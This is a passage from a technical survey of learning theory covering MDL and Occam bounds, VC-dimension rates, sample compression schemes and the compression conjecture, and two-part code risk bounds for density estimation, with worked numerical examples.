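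The total information from m labels is −log of the total prior weight of the predictors that fit them. This is also the length of the labels in a code that averages over the prior instead of naming one predictor. The average length is an entropy, so it cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible labellings. The Sauer–Shelah lemma therefore limits the expected number of mistakes on the first m labels to at most (d/2) log(em/d), which is 57 for d = 10 and m = 10,000. Haussler and colleagues prove that when inputs are drawn independently, the expected information from each label is no greater than from the one before. The probability of a mistake on the 10,000th label is therefore at most the average of the bound over all 10,000 labels, 0.0057.

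They then allow the target to come from a different distribution than the learner's prior. One special case is a fixed target h* with description length |h*| under the learner's prior. The predictors that fit the labels always include h*, so the labels carry at most |h*| bits in total. However long the sequence, the Bayes learner makes at most |h*| mistakes, and the Gibbs learner makes at most |h*| ln 2 on average. For a target of 200 bits, these limits are 200 and about 139 mistakes. Both bounds hold for any sequence of inputs fixed in advance, whatever the VC dimension.

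### Where the logarithm comes from

The factor log(m/d) in these bounds has two sources. The first is the union bound, which counts two labellings of 10,000 inputs separately even if they differ on only one input and so have almost the same error. The second is the choice among predictors that fit the data, since some may have much higher error than others.

The logarithm in the Bayes learner's bound comes only from the counting argument. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth constructed a randomised learner, based on a graph of the possible labellings, whose probability of a mistake on the mth label is at most d/m for every target. No learner does better than the Bayes learner on average over the prior, so Haussler and colleagues conclude that the Bayes learner's average mistake probability is also at most d/m. The Gibbs learner errs at most twice as often as the Bayes learner, so its bound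 is 2d/m.

These bounds are close to the actual error in some cases. For linear classifiers through the origin, with directions and inputs distributed uniformly, statistical physics calculations give an error of about 0.44d/m for Bayes and 0.62d/m for Gibbs when m is much larger than d.

The logarithmic factor can be unavoidable for a learner that may return any predictor with zero training error. Haussler and colleagues show that every such learner errs on the next label with probability at most about (d/m) ln(m/d), and that no bound covering all such learners can have a leading constant below 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63. The bound covers the maximum a posteriori rule, which picks the predictor with the most prior weight among those with zero training error. With π(h) = 2^(−|h|), this is the MDL rule that picks the shortest such predictor. This MDL rule therefore satisfies the realizable VC bound whatever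 the codeword lengths. For d = 10 and m = 10,000, the bound is 0.0069, even if h* has a codeword of a million bits.

With a badly chosen code, MDL's error can exceed d/m by a logarithmic factor. Suppose the inputs are the numbers 1 to 1,000, all equally likely, and the correct label is always 0. The class contains "always 0" and, for each number, the predictor that outputs 1 on that number alone, so its VC dimension d is 1. The code gives each of the thousand single-number predictors 10 bits and "always 0" 11 bits. As long as some number is missing from the training sample, MDL picks a predictor that outputs 1 on a missing number, and its population error is 0.001. After m = 5,000 examples, at least one number is still missing with probability above 99%, so the error is usually five times d/m = 0.0002. In general, with N numbers it takes about N ln N examples to see them all, and just before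 that point the error is still 1/N, which is about (ln m)/m.

If "always 0" had a one-bit codeword instead, MDL would return it from the start, so a good code can remove the logarithm for a particular target. To remove it for every target and source, the learner has to combine several predictors, as the Bayes learner and Hanneke's majority vote do.

In the agnostic setting, ERM reaches √(d/m), and the extra logarithm comes only from counting labellings in the proof. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David first use a second sample to prove a weaker bound. They show that the expected largest gap between training and population error in the class is at most (4 + √(ln τ))/√(2m), where τ is the largest number of labellings the class can produce on 2m inputs. For d = 10 and m = 10,000 this is about 0.094, compared with √(d/m) ≈ 0.032. Their proof randomly flips the signs of the differences between the two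 samples, an idea also used in Rademacher complexity. A refinement called chaining removes the logarithm by grouping predictors that almost agree.

### When every predictor makes mistakes

A learner that minimises λ|h| + m·H(L_S(h)) may choose a predictor with more training errors than necessary, but this does little harm inside one class of finite VC dimension. The short derivation below uses the definition of the rule and uniform convergence, and is not quoted from the literature.

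Let ĥ be the predictor that MDL chooses, and let h* be a competitor in the class with L* < 1/2. As before, the rule considers only predictors with a training error of at most 1/2. Since ĥ minimises the objective, its total is at most that of h*. Dropping the non-negative term λ|ĥ| and dividing by m gives

H(L_S(ĥ)) ≤ H(L_S(h*)) + λ|h*|/m.

Next, turn this limit on entropy into a limit on the training error. Between 0 and 1/2, H increases with slope log((1 − α)/α), which falls to zero at 1/2. Let b be the largest training error that the inequality allows. If b < 1/2, then H has at least the slope log((1 − b)/b) everywhere between L_S(h*) and b, so

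L_S(ĥ) ≤ L_S(h*) + C·λ|h*|/m, where C = 1/log((1 − b)/b).

Finally, by uniform convergence, the training and population errors of every predictor in the class differ by at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/m), with probability at least 1 − δ. Applying this once to ĥ and once to h* gives, for fixed δ,

L(ĥ) ≤ L* + O(√(d/m)) + C·λ|h*|/m.

If the fit term is the exact code length log C(m, m·L_S(h)), the approximation adds at most log(m + 1) bits to λ|h*|, which does not change the rate.

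The excess error is therefore of order √(d/m), as for ERM, plus a term that shrinks like 1/m. At λ = 1, MDL is consistent within the class, meaning that its population error is, in the limit, at most that of the best predictor with a codeword. This remains true for any λ that grows more slowly than m.

With d = 10, m = 10,000, L* = 0.10, |h*| = 200 and λ = 1, the MDL predictor can make at most about 64 more training errors than h*, or 0.6% of the sample. The term √(d/m) is about five times as large.

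The constant C grows as L* approaches 1/2, because one more error then hardly changes the length of the list of errors. If λ|h*|/m exceeds 1 − H(L*), stating h* costs more bits than it saves, and the inequality no longer restricts the learner at all. For |h*| = 200 and λ = 1, the values are as follows:

| L* | C for large m | Examples needed before the inequality restricts the learner |
|---|---|---|
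| 0.10 | 0.32 | 380 |
| 0.30 | 0.82 | 1,700 |
| 0.45 | 3.5 | 28,000 |
| 0.49 | 17 | 690,000 |

Plain MDL allows about three extra bits for each training error removed. This does little harm in a class of finite VC dimension, because the class can produce only a small fraction of the possible labellings of a large sample. If h* has 10% error on a sample of 10,000, listing its 1,000 errors takes about 4,700 bits, but a class with d = 10 can produce at most 2^114 labellings of the sample, which include almost none of the possible noise patterns. Over a class of infinite VC dimension, uniform convergence fails, and the error at λ = 1 can level off above L*.

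### Thresholds on the unit interval

For a learner that picks a threshold between 0 and 1, the description-length bound and the VC bound can differ. Suppose the inputs are uniform and a true threshold a* determines their labels without noise. Any threshold between the largest input with label 1 and the smallest input with label 0 fits the sample.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David bound the error of such a threshold directly. The error can exceed ε only if no training input falls in the interval of probability ε on one side of a*. For each side, the probability of this is at most e^(−εm), so with probability at least 1 − δ the error is at most ln(2/δ)/m. For m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.00037.

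For the description-length bound, we assign codewords to binary fractions. A fraction with k binary digits takes about 2 log k + 1 bits to state k and k − 1 bits for the digits, since the last digit is always 1. The gap between the two inputs nearest to a* is typically about 2/m wide and contains a fraction with at most about log m digits. At m = 10,000, that fraction has up to 13 digits and a codeword of about 20 bits. The Occam bound is then 0.0017, almost five times the direct bound, and the ratio of the two bounds grows like log m.

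The MDL learner returns a threshold with zero training error, so the bound of 0.00037 applies to it too. The Occam bound is larger because it counts digits that only place the threshold inside the gap, not because the MDL learner learns more slowly here.

The difference becomes much greater if the inputs are concentrated near the threshold. Let a* = 1/3, and let the inputs be uniform within 2^(−1,000) of it. No binary fraction with fewer than about 1,000 digits is that close to 1/3, so a threshold that separates the labels now takes about 1,030 bits to describe, and the Occam bound at m = 10,000 rises to 0.072. If the inputs are within 2^(−20,000) of 1/3, the Occam bound exceeds 1. The direct bound stays at 0.00037, because the ways thresholds can label the inputs depend only on the inputs' order, not their spacing.

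The spacing also doesn't affect a code built from a pooled sample. On 20,000 distinct inputs, thresholds produce 20,001 labellings, so each labelling takes 14.3 bits. With δ = 0.05, a threshold that fits the 10,000 training examples makes at most 18 errors on the other 10,000.

Knowing the input distribution would serve the same purpose, since the learner could place its codewords where the inputs are. *Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) shows that for any class of VC dimension d and any known input distribution, some accurate learner returns a predictor that carries only O(d log m) bits of information about the sample. This bound does not grow with the number of possible inputs.

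### Classes of infinite VC dimension

Only the description-length bound is useful for the class of all computer programs. This class has infinite VC dimension, so for every m it shatters some set of 2m inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that, in this case, for any learner given m examples there is a realizable source on which its error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, so no fixed number of examples guarantees low error for every program.

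Yet the Occam bound implies that MDL learns every program in the realizable setting, as Manoj and Srebro note in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length* (2023).

The two results are compatible because the hard target can change with m. A shattered set of 20,000 inputs has 2^20,000 labellings, and fewer than one in a thousand of them have a description of 19,990 bits or less. For the others, which need longer descriptions, the description-length bound with 10,000 examples is above 1. For a fixed target, |h*| stays the same as m grows, so the bound goes to zero.

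Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call a class nonuniformly learnable if there is a single learner that, for every hypothesis h in the class and any ε and δ, has error at most ε above that of h with probability at least 1 − δ, given enough examples. The number of examples needed may depend on ε, δ and h, but not on the source distribution. They prove that a class is nonuniformly learnable exactly when it is a countable union of classes of finite VC dimension.

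SRM learns any such union by giving each class a share of δ. Conversely, suppose some learner succeeds nonuniformly. For each n, let Hₙ be the set of predictors for which n examples are enough to reach an excess error of 1/8 with probability 6/7. Every predictor belongs to some Hₙ, and each Hₙ has finite VC dimension, since otherwise the lower bound above would contradict the learner's success.

The definition includes sources on which every predictor makes mistakes, so meeting it requires a rule such as SRM. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the name MDL for SRM with a description-length penalty, not for minimising the code length.

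The main example is the class of polynomial classifiers on the real line, which predict by the sign of a polynomial. Those of degree n have VC dimension n + 1, and the union over all degrees has infinite VC dimension. A natural code first states the degree and then the position of the labelling in the Sauer–Shelah list for that degree. Stating the degree adds relatively few examples to the number needed for learning. If the nth class has VC dimension n, competing with one of its members without knowing n in advance adds a number of examples proportional to (log n)/ε², while learning the class itself takes a number proportional to n/ε².

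Haussler and colleagues derive a similar result for the Bayes and Gibbs learners. Suppose the target comes from class i, of VC dimension d_i, with probability α_i. The expected number of mistakes on the first m labels is then at most

½·(H(α) + log(m + 1)·Σ α_i d_i),

where H(α) is the entropy of the choice of class. The sum acts as an effective VC dimension, which can be finite even when the union has infinite VC dimension. If α_i = 2^(−i) and d_i = i, both the entropy and the effective dimension equal 2, and the bound for 10,000 labels is about 14 mistakes.

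The number of examples needed for a nonuniform guarantee depends on |h*|, which is unknown, so it cannot be computed in advance. The learner can only compute the bound for the predictor it has found and collect more data if the bound is too large. No choice of code or weights makes the class of all binary functions on an infinite set of inputs nonuniformly learnable, because that class is not a countable union of classes of finite VC dimension.

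## Sample compression: describing a predictor by a few training examples

No prefix code can assign a codeword to every threshold on the real line, and a code for binary fractions needs thousands of bits when the inputs cluster very tightly around the threshold. A learner can avoid both problems by using a training example to specify the threshold. In a sample of 10,000, the description "1 up to the input of example 4,217 and 0 beyond it" takes about 13 bits, however many digits that input has.

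Littlestone and Warmuth (1986), in *Relating Data Compression and Learnability*, turned this idea into a general method. A sample compression scheme for a class consists of two rules, a compressor and a reconstructor. The compressor takes any sample that some predictor in the class fits without error and keeps at most k of the labelled examples, sometimes adding b extra bits. The reconstructor uses only what the compressor kept to build a predictor that is correct on the whole sample, including the discarded examples. The same k and b must work for samples of every size, but the rebuilt predictor need not belong to the class.

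For thresholds, k = 1 is enough. The compressor keeps the largest input with label 1, and the reconstructor outputs 1 up to that input and 0 beyond it. If no example has label 1, the compressor keeps nothing and the reconstructor always outputs 0.

Floyd and Warmuth (1995), in *Sample Compression, Learnability, and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, give the example of axis-parallel rectangles in the plane, where points inside the rectangle have label 1. The compressor keeps the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest points with label 1, and the reconstructor draws the smallest rectangle around them. This rectangle contains every example with label 1 and lies inside the true rectangle, so it contains no example with label 0. The compression size is k = 4, which is also the VC dimension of the class.

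### Testing each candidate on the examples left out

Suppose we choose k positions in the sample, such as 3, 58, 901 and 7,002, before looking at any data. The reconstructor builds a predictor from the examples at these positions alone, so the other m − k examples can serve as a fresh test set. If the predictor's population error is above ε, it fits all m − k test examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m−k).

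The compressor chooses its positions after seeing the data, but there are only C(m, k) sets of positions to choose from. By the union bound, the probability that the scheme produces a predictor with population error above ε is at most

C(m, k)·(1 − ε)^(m−k).

This is Littlestone and Warmuth's bound. If the compressor also sends b extra bits, there are 2^b times as many candidates. Setting the result equal to δ and solving for ε as in the Occam bound gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

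L(h) ≤ ((log C(m, k) + b)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(m − k).

A scheme that sometimes keeps fewer than k examples has slightly more candidates, which hardly changes the bound when m is much larger than k. For m = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and no extra bits, the values are as follows:

| Class | VC dimension d | Kept examples k | Bits to name them | Bound on L(h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1 | 1 | 13 | 0.0012 |
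| Half-planes | 3 | 2 | 26 | 0.0021 |
| Axis-parallel rectangles | 4 | 4 | 49 | 0.0037 |
| Unions of at most five intervals | 10 | 10 | 111 | 0.0080 |

The half-planes show that k can be smaller than d.

### Why this code may depend on the sample

The formula is the Occam bound for a description of log C(m, k) + b bits, with m − k examples in place of m. When k = 0, this reduces to the Occam bound for a uniform code of b bits. For k = 10 and m = 10,000, naming the kept examples takes 111 bits, close to the 114 bits that the labelling code uses for d = 10.

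An ordinary prior must not depend on the training inputs, since a predictor that merely memorises them could then get a short codeword. In a compression scheme, each codeword is a list of positions, and its length does not depend on the data. The sample affects only which predictor the codeword stands for, and only through the k kept examples, which the bound excludes from the test. To describe the predictor that memorises the training inputs, the compressor would have to keep all m examples. Naming them would take no bits, since C(m, m) = 1, but no examples would be left to test the predictor on.

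The bound for thresholds is therefore 0.0012 even if all the inputs lie within 2^(−20,000) of the true threshold, a case in which the Occam bound for binary fractions exceeds 1.

Extra bits help when the kept examples alone are ambiguous. To describe a union of three rectangles, the compressor keeps 12 points and uses 29 bits to specify which points belong to which rectangle. The description takes about 159 bits in total, and the bound at m = 10,000 is 0.011. If the learner does not know the number of rectangles n in advance, k can vary with the target, just as |h*| does. Finding the smallest number of rectangles that fits a sample is computationally hard, so Littlestone and Warmuth use a fast approximation that may need about n log m rectangles. The description then grows with the sample, but slowly enough for the bound to go to zero.

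### Samples that do not compress perfectly

Floyd and Warmuth compare their approach with Rissanen's MDL. They count examples instead of bits, and suggest that an MDL learner that could save only examples would minimise the number it saves plus the number it then gets wrong.

Littlestone and Warmuth had already analysed schemes that get up to l of the discarded examples wrong. Their bound counts C(m, k)·C(m − k, l) candidates, which corresponds to a description of

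log C(m, k) + log C(m − k, l) bits.

This is the length of a two-part code. The resulting bound on the population error is loose when there are many training errors. With k = 10 and 1,000 errors in 10,000 examples, the training error is only 0.10 but the bound is 0.31. If the training error stays at 0.10, the bound stays near 0.30 however large the sample.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a better result. Applied to each candidate on the m − k examples left out, it limits the gap between the error there and the population error to

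√((ln C(m, k) + ln(1/δ))/(2(m − k))).

In the same example the gap is at most 0.063, so the population error is at most about 0.16. Here the list of errors does not count towards the predictor's complexity, and the gap shrinks like 1/√m, up to a logarithmic factor.

### The logarithm again

For fixed δ, the bound for error-free schemes is of order (k/m) log(m/k). Floyd and Warmuth point out that some classes of VC dimension d have a learner that uses a scheme of size d and whose error bound still needs the logarithmic factor.

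A symmetry argument removes the factor for rectangles. Suppose we draw m + 1 examples, set one aside at random, and build the rectangle from the other m. This rectangle can be wrong on the example set aside only if that example is one of the four the scheme would keep from the full set, because leaving out any other example does not change the rectangle. The probability of this is at most 4/(m + 1), so for m = 10,000 the expected population error is at most 0.0004, about a ninth of the 95% bound in the table. The same argument works for any stable scheme, meaning one whose result stays the same when an example it would discard is removed from the sample.

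### From learnability to compression

A class with a compression scheme of fixed size k must have finite VC dimension. If the class shattered 8k inputs, it would produce 2^(8k) labellings of them, and each would need a different selection of kept examples. The lecture notes *Compression and VC-Dimension* show that there are fewer than 2^(8k) ways to keep at most k labelled examples, so the class cannot shatter 8k inputs. For k = 1, there are 17 possible selections for the 256 labellings of 8 inputs. A sharper count by Floyd and Warmuth, cited in *Sample compression schemes for balls in structurally sparse graphs* (Bourneuf, Hodor and colleagues, 2026), shows that every class of VC dimension d needs a scheme of size at least d/5.

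Littlestone and Warmuth asked whether the converse holds, that is, whether every class of finite VC dimension has a scheme whose size does not grow with m. Every finite class has one. With a uniform prior, the Bayes learner from the previous section takes a majority vote among the predictors that fit the labels so far, and it makes at most log |H| mistakes. Floyd and Warmuth run this learner through the inputs in a fixed order and update it only on the examples it gets wrong. It still makes at most log |H| mistakes, and the examples it gets wrong are enough to reproduce all its predictions.

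With any other prior, the learner keeps at most |h*| examples, but naming an example usually takes several bits. A uniform code describes any of 1,024 predictors in 10 bits, while naming 10 kept examples out of 10,000 takes 111 bits. Compression helps mainly when a class has too many predictors for a prefix code to give the right one a short codeword.

For infinite classes, Floyd and Warmuth found schemes of size d whenever the class is maximum, meaning that it produces as many labellings as the Sauer–Shelah lemma allows on every finite set of inputs. Unions of at most n intervals are an example. For any d inputs in a finite set, there is exactly one way to label the remaining inputs so that the result stays in the class whatever labels the d inputs have. The d inputs therefore determine a labelling of the rest, and the compressor searches for d training examples that determine the correct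 one. In the class of predictors that output 1 on at most two inputs, for example, any two inputs determine the label 0 for all the others.

Floyd and Warmuth hoped to extend this to every class by adding predictors until the class becomes maximum, without increasing its VC dimension by more than a constant factor. Bourneuf and colleagues report that Zachary Chase and four co-authors have since shown that this is not always possible. Some classes of VC dimension d fit only inside maximum classes whose VC dimension is exponential in d.

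### A scheme for every class of finite VC dimension

Moran and Yehudayoff (2015) answered Littlestone and Warmuth's question in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes*. They proved that every class of VC dimension d has a scheme of size 2^(O(d)), whatever the sample size m. Earlier schemes, based on boosting (combining many weak predictors into an accurate one), kept on the order of d log m examples.

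The proof starts from the fact that classes of finite VC dimension d are learnable. So for any weighting of the training examples, some O(d) of them are enough to build a predictor whose weighted error is at most 1/3. The proof then uses a game in which one player picks a training example and the other picks a predictor built from O(d) examples. The second player wins if the predictor labels the example correctly. For any random strategy the first player uses, the second has a reply that wins with probability at least 2/3. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the second player also has a single random strategy that wins with probability at least 2/3 on every training example.

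This strategy may involve very many predictors, so the next step is to draw a few at random from it and take their majority vote. Using a union bound to show that the vote is correct on all m examples would require about log m voters. Moran and Yehudayoff avoid this by exchanging the roles of inputs and predictors. Each input x defines a function that maps a predictor h to the label h(x), and the VC dimension of these functions is called the dual VC dimension, d*. With O(d*) voters, the share that is correct on each example is within 1/8 of its expected value, so it is at least 2/3 − 1/8 ≈ 0.54, which is a majority. The compressor keeps the O(d·d*) examples that define the voters, plus extra bits that specify which examples belong to which voter.

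The exponential size comes from d*, which can be almost 2^(d+1). Ignoring constants, the bound for d = 10 is about 20,000 kept examples, twice the size of a sample of 10,000. d* is much smaller for some classes. For example, linear classifiers through the origin in r dimensions have d* ≤ r, which gives a scheme of size O(r² log r).

### The sample compression conjecture

Floyd and Warmuth asked whether every class has a compression scheme of size O(d). This became known as the sample compression conjecture, and Warmuth offered $600 for a solution. Several announced results were later withdrawn. Chase (2022), in *Optimally compressing VC classes*, claimed a scheme of size d for every class, but an empty version replaced the paper the next day. Mansouri and Zilles (2022), in *A Labelled Sample Compression Scheme of Size at Most Quadratic*, claimed a quadratic bound and withdrew the paper after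 four days.

Liu and Li (2026), in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, also claimed at first to have resolved the conjecture. Their version of 2 April, which has a new title, claims only that d well-chosen examples are enough to teach any predictor in a finite class under a rule against collusion. This does not settle the conjecture, because a teacher may choose from all possible inputs, while a compressor is limited to those in the sample. In April 2026, Bourneuf and colleagues called the conjecture "wide open".

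*Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) made the first large advance since Moran and Yehudayoff's, proving that O(d² log² d) examples and O(d log² d) extra bits are always enough. A team of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model found the proof without hints, at a cost of about $344. The agents' first scheme had size about d^16, which they reduced in stages. The human authors then simplified the proof.

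The new scheme also uses a majority vote, but it does not store each voter separately. The compressor and reconstructor use the same order for the predictors in the class, fixed in advance. The compressor then keeps w inputs. For each labelling that the class can produce on these inputs, the first predictor in the order with that labelling becomes a voter. A few inputs can therefore select many voters, though by the Sauer–Shelah lemma there are at most (w + 1)^d. Another O(d log d) labelled examples determine the voters' weights, through an algorithm that repeatedly lowers the weight of voters that get an example wrong.

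The difficult part is choosing inputs that select good enough voters. The proof adds inputs in rounds and tracks the entropy of a probability distribution over the labellings of the chosen inputs. Each round raises this entropy by more than 1/128 of a bit unless it finishes the search. The entropy cannot exceed d log(w + 1), so the search ends after O(d log d) rounds. Each round adds O(d log d) inputs, apart from a larger final batch.

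With the constants in the published proof, the guaranteed size for d = 10 is in the hundreds of billions of examples, so the theorem is useful for showing how the size grows with d, but not for samples of realistic size. The conjecture is still unresolved. After the new result, Chernikov (2026) wrote in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* that the linear bound "remains open". Chernikov also proves that a scheme of size 2^(O(d)) exists even if the rebuilt predictor must belong to the class, a requirement that a majority vote may not meet.

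### What the schemes imply for rates

In the realizable setting, each of these schemes gives an error bound that shrinks like 1/m for fixed d, up to a logarithmic factor. Ignoring constants, a scheme of size d gives a bound of (d/m) log(m/d), the same as the VC bound for any predictor with no training errors. The bound for Cai and colleagues' scheme is larger by a factor of roughly d log² d, and the bound for Moran and Yehudayoff's is larger by a factor exponential in d. A proof of the conjecture would show that a learner can always describe an accurate predictor in about d log(m/d) bits by identifying some of its training examples, but it would not improve on the classical rate.

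The schemes also work in the agnostic setting. Cai and colleagues describe a method due to Ofir David, Moran and Yehudayoff. The learner first runs ERM, then sets aside the examples that the resulting predictor gets wrong and compresses the rest. The rebuilt predictor makes no more training errors than the ERM predictor. With the Hoeffding bound above, this gives an excess error of order √((k/m) log(m/k)) for a scheme that keeps k examples and uses few extra bits.

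Compression can give a much better bound than the VC dimension when the sample is easier to classify than the worst case for the class. The perceptron is a learner for linear classifiers that adjusts its weights after each mistake. If all inputs have length at most 1 and lie at least γ away from a separating plane through the origin, the perceptron makes at most 1/γ² mistakes. The examples it gets wrong form a compressed sample of at most 1/γ² examples. Cai and colleagues note that this holds even in a space of infinitely many dimensions, where linear classifiers have infinite VC dimension. For γ = 0.1 and m = 10,000 training examples, naming the at most 100 kept examples takes about 800 bits, and the population error is at most 0.057 with 95% confidence.

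## Convergence rates of two-part codes for probability models

The bounds so far limit how often a predictor gets a label wrong, but Rissanen's original problem was to estimate a probability distribution. The learner sees m outcomes, drawn independently from an unknown distribution p, and has to choose a distribution q close to p from a countable list. Each q on the list has a description length |q|, and the lengths satisfy Kraft's inequality. MDL chooses the q that minimises the two-part code length |q| + log(1/q(S)), where q(S) is the probability that q gives to the whole sample S. For continuous outcomes, densities replace probabilities. Each q models the randomness in the data, so it can be exactly right even when individual outcomes are uncertain, as when q gives heads probability 0.3 for a coin that has that bias.

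### The index of resolvability

The divergence KL(p‖q), which an earlier section defined for two coins, is in general the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over outcomes x drawn from p. Barron and Cover (1991), in *Correction to "Minimum Complexity Density Estimation"*, which repairs a misprint in their main paper of the same year, define the index of resolvability of p as

R_m(p) = min over q of [KL(p‖q) + |q|/m].

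The first term is an approximation error, and the second is the complexity of q divided by the number of outcomes, m. A longer description is worthwhile only if it lowers the divergence by more than the number of extra bits divided by m.

Take a coin that lands heads with probability 0.3, and let the list contain every fraction with finitely many binary digits, with the code used earlier for thresholds. The number 0.3 has infinitely many binary digits, so it is not on the list. The fraction that attains the minimum depends on the sample size:

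| m | Best fraction | Description in bits | KL(p‖q) | R_m(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.119 | 0.219 |
| 100 | 1/4 | 4 | 0.0092 | 0.049 |
| 1,000 | 5/16 | 8 | 0.0005 | 0.0085 |
| 10,000 | 19/64 | 10 | 0.00003 | 0.0010 |

On any sample, the two-part description that MDL chooses is at most as long as the one that uses the best fraction in the table. Its average length therefore exceeds that of an ideal code based on p by at most m times the index R_m(p), or about 10 bits for 10,000 flips.

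### Measuring the error of an estimate

KL(p‖q) is an awkward measure of a learner's error because it can be infinite. If a coin lands heads 1% of the time, ten flips will probably all be tails, and a learner might then choose a model that gives heads zero probability. Coding a later heads under that model would take infinitely many bits, although the two distributions hardly differ.

Two other measures avoid this problem. Both use the affinity A(p, q) = Σ √(p(x)q(x)), which is 1 when the distributions are equal and 0 when they have no outcome in common. The squared Hellinger distance is

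Σ (√p(x) − √q(x))² = 2 − 2A(p, q),

and the Rényi divergence of order 1/2 is

D(p, q) = −2 log A(p, q).

For the 1% coin and "never heads", D is about 0.015 bits. In general, D(p, q) is at least the squared Hellinger distance and at most KL(p‖q), so an upper bound on D also bounds the Hellinger distance. When p and q are close, D is about half KL(p‖q).

### The risk bound

The standard bound applies to a learner with penalty weight λ = 2, which minimises 2|q| + log(1/q(S)). Let q̂ be the distribution it chooses. Then, on average over samples,

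D(p, q̂) ≤ min over q of [KL(p‖q) + 2|q|/m],

and the right-hand side is at most twice the index of resolvability. Barron, Huang and colleagues (2008), in *MDL, Penalized Likelihood, and Statistical Risk*, give a short proof from Jonathan Li's thesis. They write n for the sample size and use natural logarithms in the proof, but the argument is the same in bits.

Start with a fixed q. Over outcomes drawn from p, the average of √(q(x)/p(x)) is A(p, q). Since the outcomes are independent, the average of √(q(S)/p(S)) over samples is A(p, q)^m. The ratio

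r(q) = √(q(S)/p(S)) / A(p, q)^m

therefore has an average of 1, whatever q is. Next, add up these ratios with the weights from the code:

W = Σ 2^(−|q|)·r(q).

By Kraft's inequality, the average of W is at most 1. No term in the sum is negative, so the term for q̂ is at most W, even though the learner chose q̂ after seeing the sample. Taking logarithms, doubling and rearranging gives

m·D(p, q̂) ≤ log(p(S)/q̂(S)) + 2|q̂| + 2 log W.

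The average of log W is at most the logarithm of the average of W, and so at most zero. The other two terms on the right are what the learner minimises, apart from log p(S), which is the same for every q. Their average is therefore at most m·KL(p‖q) + 2|q| for any q on the list. Dividing by m completes the proof.

As in the Occam bound, Kraft's inequality ensures that the result holds even though the learner chooses q̂ after seeing the data. The proof also gives a high-probability version. By Markov's inequality, W exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the last term adds at most 2 log(1/δ)/m to the bound on D(p, q̂). For δ = 0.05 and m = 10,000, this is 0.0009 bits.

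### Why the proof needs a penalty weight above 1

The doubled penalty comes from the square root. To recover log q̂(S) from √q̂(S), the proof doubles the logarithm, and this also doubles |q̂|. With the power 1/λ in place of the square root, the same steps work for a learner with penalty weight λ. They bound the Rényi divergence of order α = 1 − 1/λ, which is

−(1/(1 − α))·log Σ p(x)^α·q(x)^(1−α).

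As λ falls to 1, the order of the divergence falls to 0. If p and q give positive probability to the same outcomes, the divergence of order 0 is zero however different those probabilities are, so at λ = 1 the inequality is true but doesn't limit how much p and q can differ.

Zhang (2006), in *From ε-Entropy to KL-Entropy*, proved a finite-sample bound for every λ above 1, where Barron and Cover had given only an asymptotic rate. For λ between 1 and 2 it implies that, on average,

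D(p, q̂) ≤ (1/(λ − 1))·min over q of [KL(p‖q) + λ|q|/m].

If p is on the list, the right-hand side is at most λ/(λ − 1) times |p|/m. The factor λ/(λ − 1) is 2 at λ = 2, 11 at λ = 1.1 and 101 at λ = 1.01.

### Rates for lists and for parametric families

When the list contains p, we can set q = p in the index, which makes the first term zero, so the index is at most |p|/m. For a distribution with a 200-bit codeword and m = 10,000 outcomes, the risk bound at λ = 2 is 0.04 bits. Shuffling the codewords, as Chi and Geman did, changes |p| but not the 1/m rate.

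This rate and the 1/√m rate for agnostic classification apply to different measures of error, so they can't be compared directly. D grows with the square of an error in the probabilities. For a fair coin, a D of 0.0001 bits corresponds to an estimate of the heads probability that is off by about 0.008. A D of order 1/m therefore corresponds to an error of order 1/√m in the probability.

Most statistical models have continuous parameters, which no prefix code can list in full. A two-part code has to round them, and the precision involves a trade-off. For a heads probability near 1/2 and 10,000 flips, the options are as follows:

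| Grid spacing | Bits to state the parameter | Bits lost to rounding, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 72 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.007 |

The best spacing is about 1/√m, which is 0.01 for m = 10,000. The sample is too small to determine any further digits. Stating a parameter to this precision takes about ½ log m bits, so k parameters take (k/2) log m. These figures hold when KL(p‖q) grows with the square of the rounding error. For a uniform distribution between 0 and an unknown endpoint, it grows in direct proportion to the error. Barron and colleagues note that in such cases the best precision is about 1/m, which doubles the length to k log m bits.

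When the parameters are encoded with (k/2) log m bits, the risk bound at λ = 2 is about (k log m)/m. The classical rate for a smooth family is k/m. For k = 10 and m = 10,000, ignoring constants, the bound is 0.013 and the classical rate is 0.001.

### Where the extra logarithm comes from

A code length adds up errors over the whole sample, while the classical rate describes only the error at the end. When a code predicts each outcome from the ones before it, its excess length equals the sum of its KL errors at each step, as Barron and colleagues explain. If the error after i outcomes is about k/(2i) in natural units, the total after m outcomes is about (k/2) ln m natural units, or (k/2) log m bits. Dividing by m gives the average error over the sequence, which is larger than the final error because early predictions are poor. Brinda and Klusowski (2017) point out in *Finite-sample risk bounds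 for maximum likelihood estimation with arbitrary penalties* that resolvability bounds for smooth parametric families therefore cannot improve on the order (log m)/m.

The estimator itself can do better than the bound. Zhang's first theorem still has the logarithm, because it charges for every digit of the parameter, including those that only rule out values far from the truth. The data rule out those values anyway. A second theorem replaces |q| with a localised complexity, which at λ = 2 is

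|q| + log Σ π(q′)·2^(−m·D(p, q′)/4), where the sum runs over every q′ on the list.

The added logarithm is never positive. It is strongly negative when most of the prior weight is on distributions far from p, since these contribute almost nothing to the sum. For the fair coin and a grid of 100 values, |q| is 6.6 bits but the localised complexity is about 1.8. The localised complexity stays near 1.8 as m grows and the grid becomes finer, which gives the classical rate of 1/m. The theorem has an additional factor of 2, so at m = 10,000 the bound improves only from 0.0013 to 0.0007.

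Brinda and Klusowski obtain a rate of order 1/m by a similar method and allow any penalty, including none. Their results also cover some families with unbounded parameters, for which a grid has infinitely many points, so a uniform code is impossible.

### Smooth densities

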